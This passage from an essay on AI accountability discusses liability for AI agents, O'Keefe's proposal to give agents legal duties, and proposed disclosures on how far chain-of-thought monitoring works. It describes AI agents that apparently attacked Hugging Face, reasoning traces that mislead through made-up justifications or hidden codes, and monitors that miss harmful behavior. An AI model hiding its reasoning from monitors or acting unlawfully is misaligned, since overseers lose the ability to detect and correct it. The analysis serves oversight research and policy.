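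Gervais and Nay (2026) give grounds for an objection in *The Phantom Agent*, where they point out that legal intent has never been a simple report of what was in someone's mind. Courts routinely infer it from conduct, attribute it to corporations and sometimes treat it as a convenient fiction. If so, a court could treat an AI system whose reasoning it can't read as it treats a defendant who stays silent. It could also hold the company liable without asking about the system's reasons. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, favors changing liability law so that AI companies answer for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the most important gaps in current liability concern model developers.

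The objection works well for hacking, because a break-in causes harm that the victim can usually detect and is wrong whatever the agent's reason. It works less well for hiring. Rejecting a candidate isn't wrong in itself, but the reason may make it discriminatory. A candidate who doesn't know they were rejected because of their age doesn't know they have grounds to sue. Repeated tests can still expose a bias without a readable trace, so the law could still be enforced in some cases against the use of an unmonitorable hiring model. But someone would have to suspect the bias first, and a trace can sometimes give them reason to.

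Being able to monitor a system also doesn't help if nobody keeps the records. Some American states require developers to report safety incidents, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) observes that these laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A duty to preserve the traces, the logs and a runnable copy of the model would be a modest addition to the duty to report.

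### Legal duties for AI agents

A more radical proposal would place duties on the AI system itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and argues that developers should design them to obey the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal task even if its user ordered it.

Requiring AI agents to follow the law raises a problem, because the law imposes duties on persons and an AI agent isn't one. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares this requirement to saying that "cows should follow the law". One solution is a legal fiction under which an agent breaks the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe prefers to make agents "legal actors", with real duties but not necessarily any rights.

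O'Keefe's main argument is that the comparison with humans will get harder to make. An agent may copy itself, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase its own memory, and a jury would struggle to decide whether a human who did that would have acted illegally. The comparison also fails for laws written only for AI. Suppose a law forbade agents to delete the record of their own reasoning. No human could break that law, so comparing an agent with a human would not show whether the agent had broken it. The last argument concerns employers' liability for certain wrongs that their employees commit at work. Some scholars want to extend this liability to people who use AI agents, but it applies only if the agent has committed a wrong, which requires the agent to have had a duty.

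One objection is that a duty means little to an agent that can't pay damages or go to prison. In Bovens's terms, a forum could judge the agent's conduct, but someone else would have to face the consequences. O'Keefe can accept this, since the employer rule is meant to make the human or company pay. Another objection is that a company might use the agent as a scapegoat. It could do so if lawmakers adopted the agent's duties alone, but adding the employer rule would make the company liable for the agent's conduct.

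For duties of explanation, the strongest objection to the proposal seems to be that they don't need a new kind of legal actor. A legislature that wants agents to preserve their reasoning can require developers to build agents that do so, and fine developers who don't. O'Keefe also concedes that lawmakers could use the fiction to extend the employer rule, and objects mainly that this would take an additional change. The proposal is more useful when an agent breaks the law in a way that no rule for developers covers. Even then, the developer or the user would have to give the explanation, for the reasons already given for treating a model's account as evidence.

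### Reporting on whether traces can be monitored

Developers could tell the public how well their models' reasoning traces support monitoring. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that they report five indicators with each new model or every quarter. The current version updates one from July 2026 and covers what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October.

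| Indicator | What developers would report | What the three developers report now |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Terms on which qualified outsiders can read raw traces and check relevant details of the model's architecture | All partial. Some developers gave METR raw traces in a pilot project |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the traces, on a scale from 0 to 4 | All partial. Google DeepMind already uses the proposed measure |
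| Faithfulness | Scores on several tests, before and after the later stages of training | All partial. Anthropic and OpenAI use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't report systematically |
| Detection | The share of harmful behavior that escapes the monitor, and how the tested monitor differs from the one in use | All partial. No common benchmark exists |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with traces than with the model's actions alone | All full, but with different tasks and measures |

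The faithfulness indicator needs several tests because a trace can mislead in different ways. Planted hints can expose a justification that a model made up after reaching an answer. Editing the trace should reveal cases where the model needs to write something but the words don't reflect its computation. If the trace contains a hidden code, rewording it without changing its apparent meaning should make the model perform worse.

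Davies and Bearman chose the five indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored on criteria such as how informative each one is and whether outsiders could verify it. They argue that reporting all five is feasible because at least one developer has reported each of them. But in their own audit, uplift is the only indicator on which any developer gets full marks, so nobody has yet shown that full reporting of the other four is practical.

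Davies and Bearman deliberately don't say which tests developers should use, partly to make the indicators harder to game. But a developer could then choose the tests on which its model looks best, and buyers couldn't compare models. Davies and Bearman themselves complain that current reports are hard to compare. A reasonable compromise would be to require one common test for each indicator and let developers add others.

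A larger omission is that Davies and Bearman's proposal does not address how much of a model's activity the monitor covers. OpenAI has said that its trace monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. A developer could report an excellent detection rate for a monitor that it had switched off, or that covered only part of its traffic. Stating the share of activity covered would add one line to the report.

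Disclosure also doesn't stop traces from getting worse. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models, drew a good deal of criticism and released it anyway. Davies and Bearman accept that reputational pressure may not be enough. They discuss a proposal by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan to make any developer that moves away from written reasoning show that monitorability hasn't suffered. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues want developers to report how much computation a model can do in sequence without a readable intermediate step, and to have outsiders verify the figure.

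The five indicators would provide information for what Bovens calls a forum, but they would not create one. Outsiders with access to raw traces could at least question the developer's figures, so Davies and Bearman want embedded evaluators or an independent verification body to repeat the audit. Someone would still need the power to act on the results.

The hiring company has some of that power as a customer. It could refuse to buy a model without these disclosures, and it could require the developer in the contract to keep the version the company used and show the raw traces to an auditor if a candidate appeals. The auditor could then check whether the letter about the certificate was true by examining the trace from the candidate's own case and running the comparison again. This would be more useful than a good faithfulness score, which wouldn't prove that the letter was true because the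 developer's tests probably don't involve job applications.
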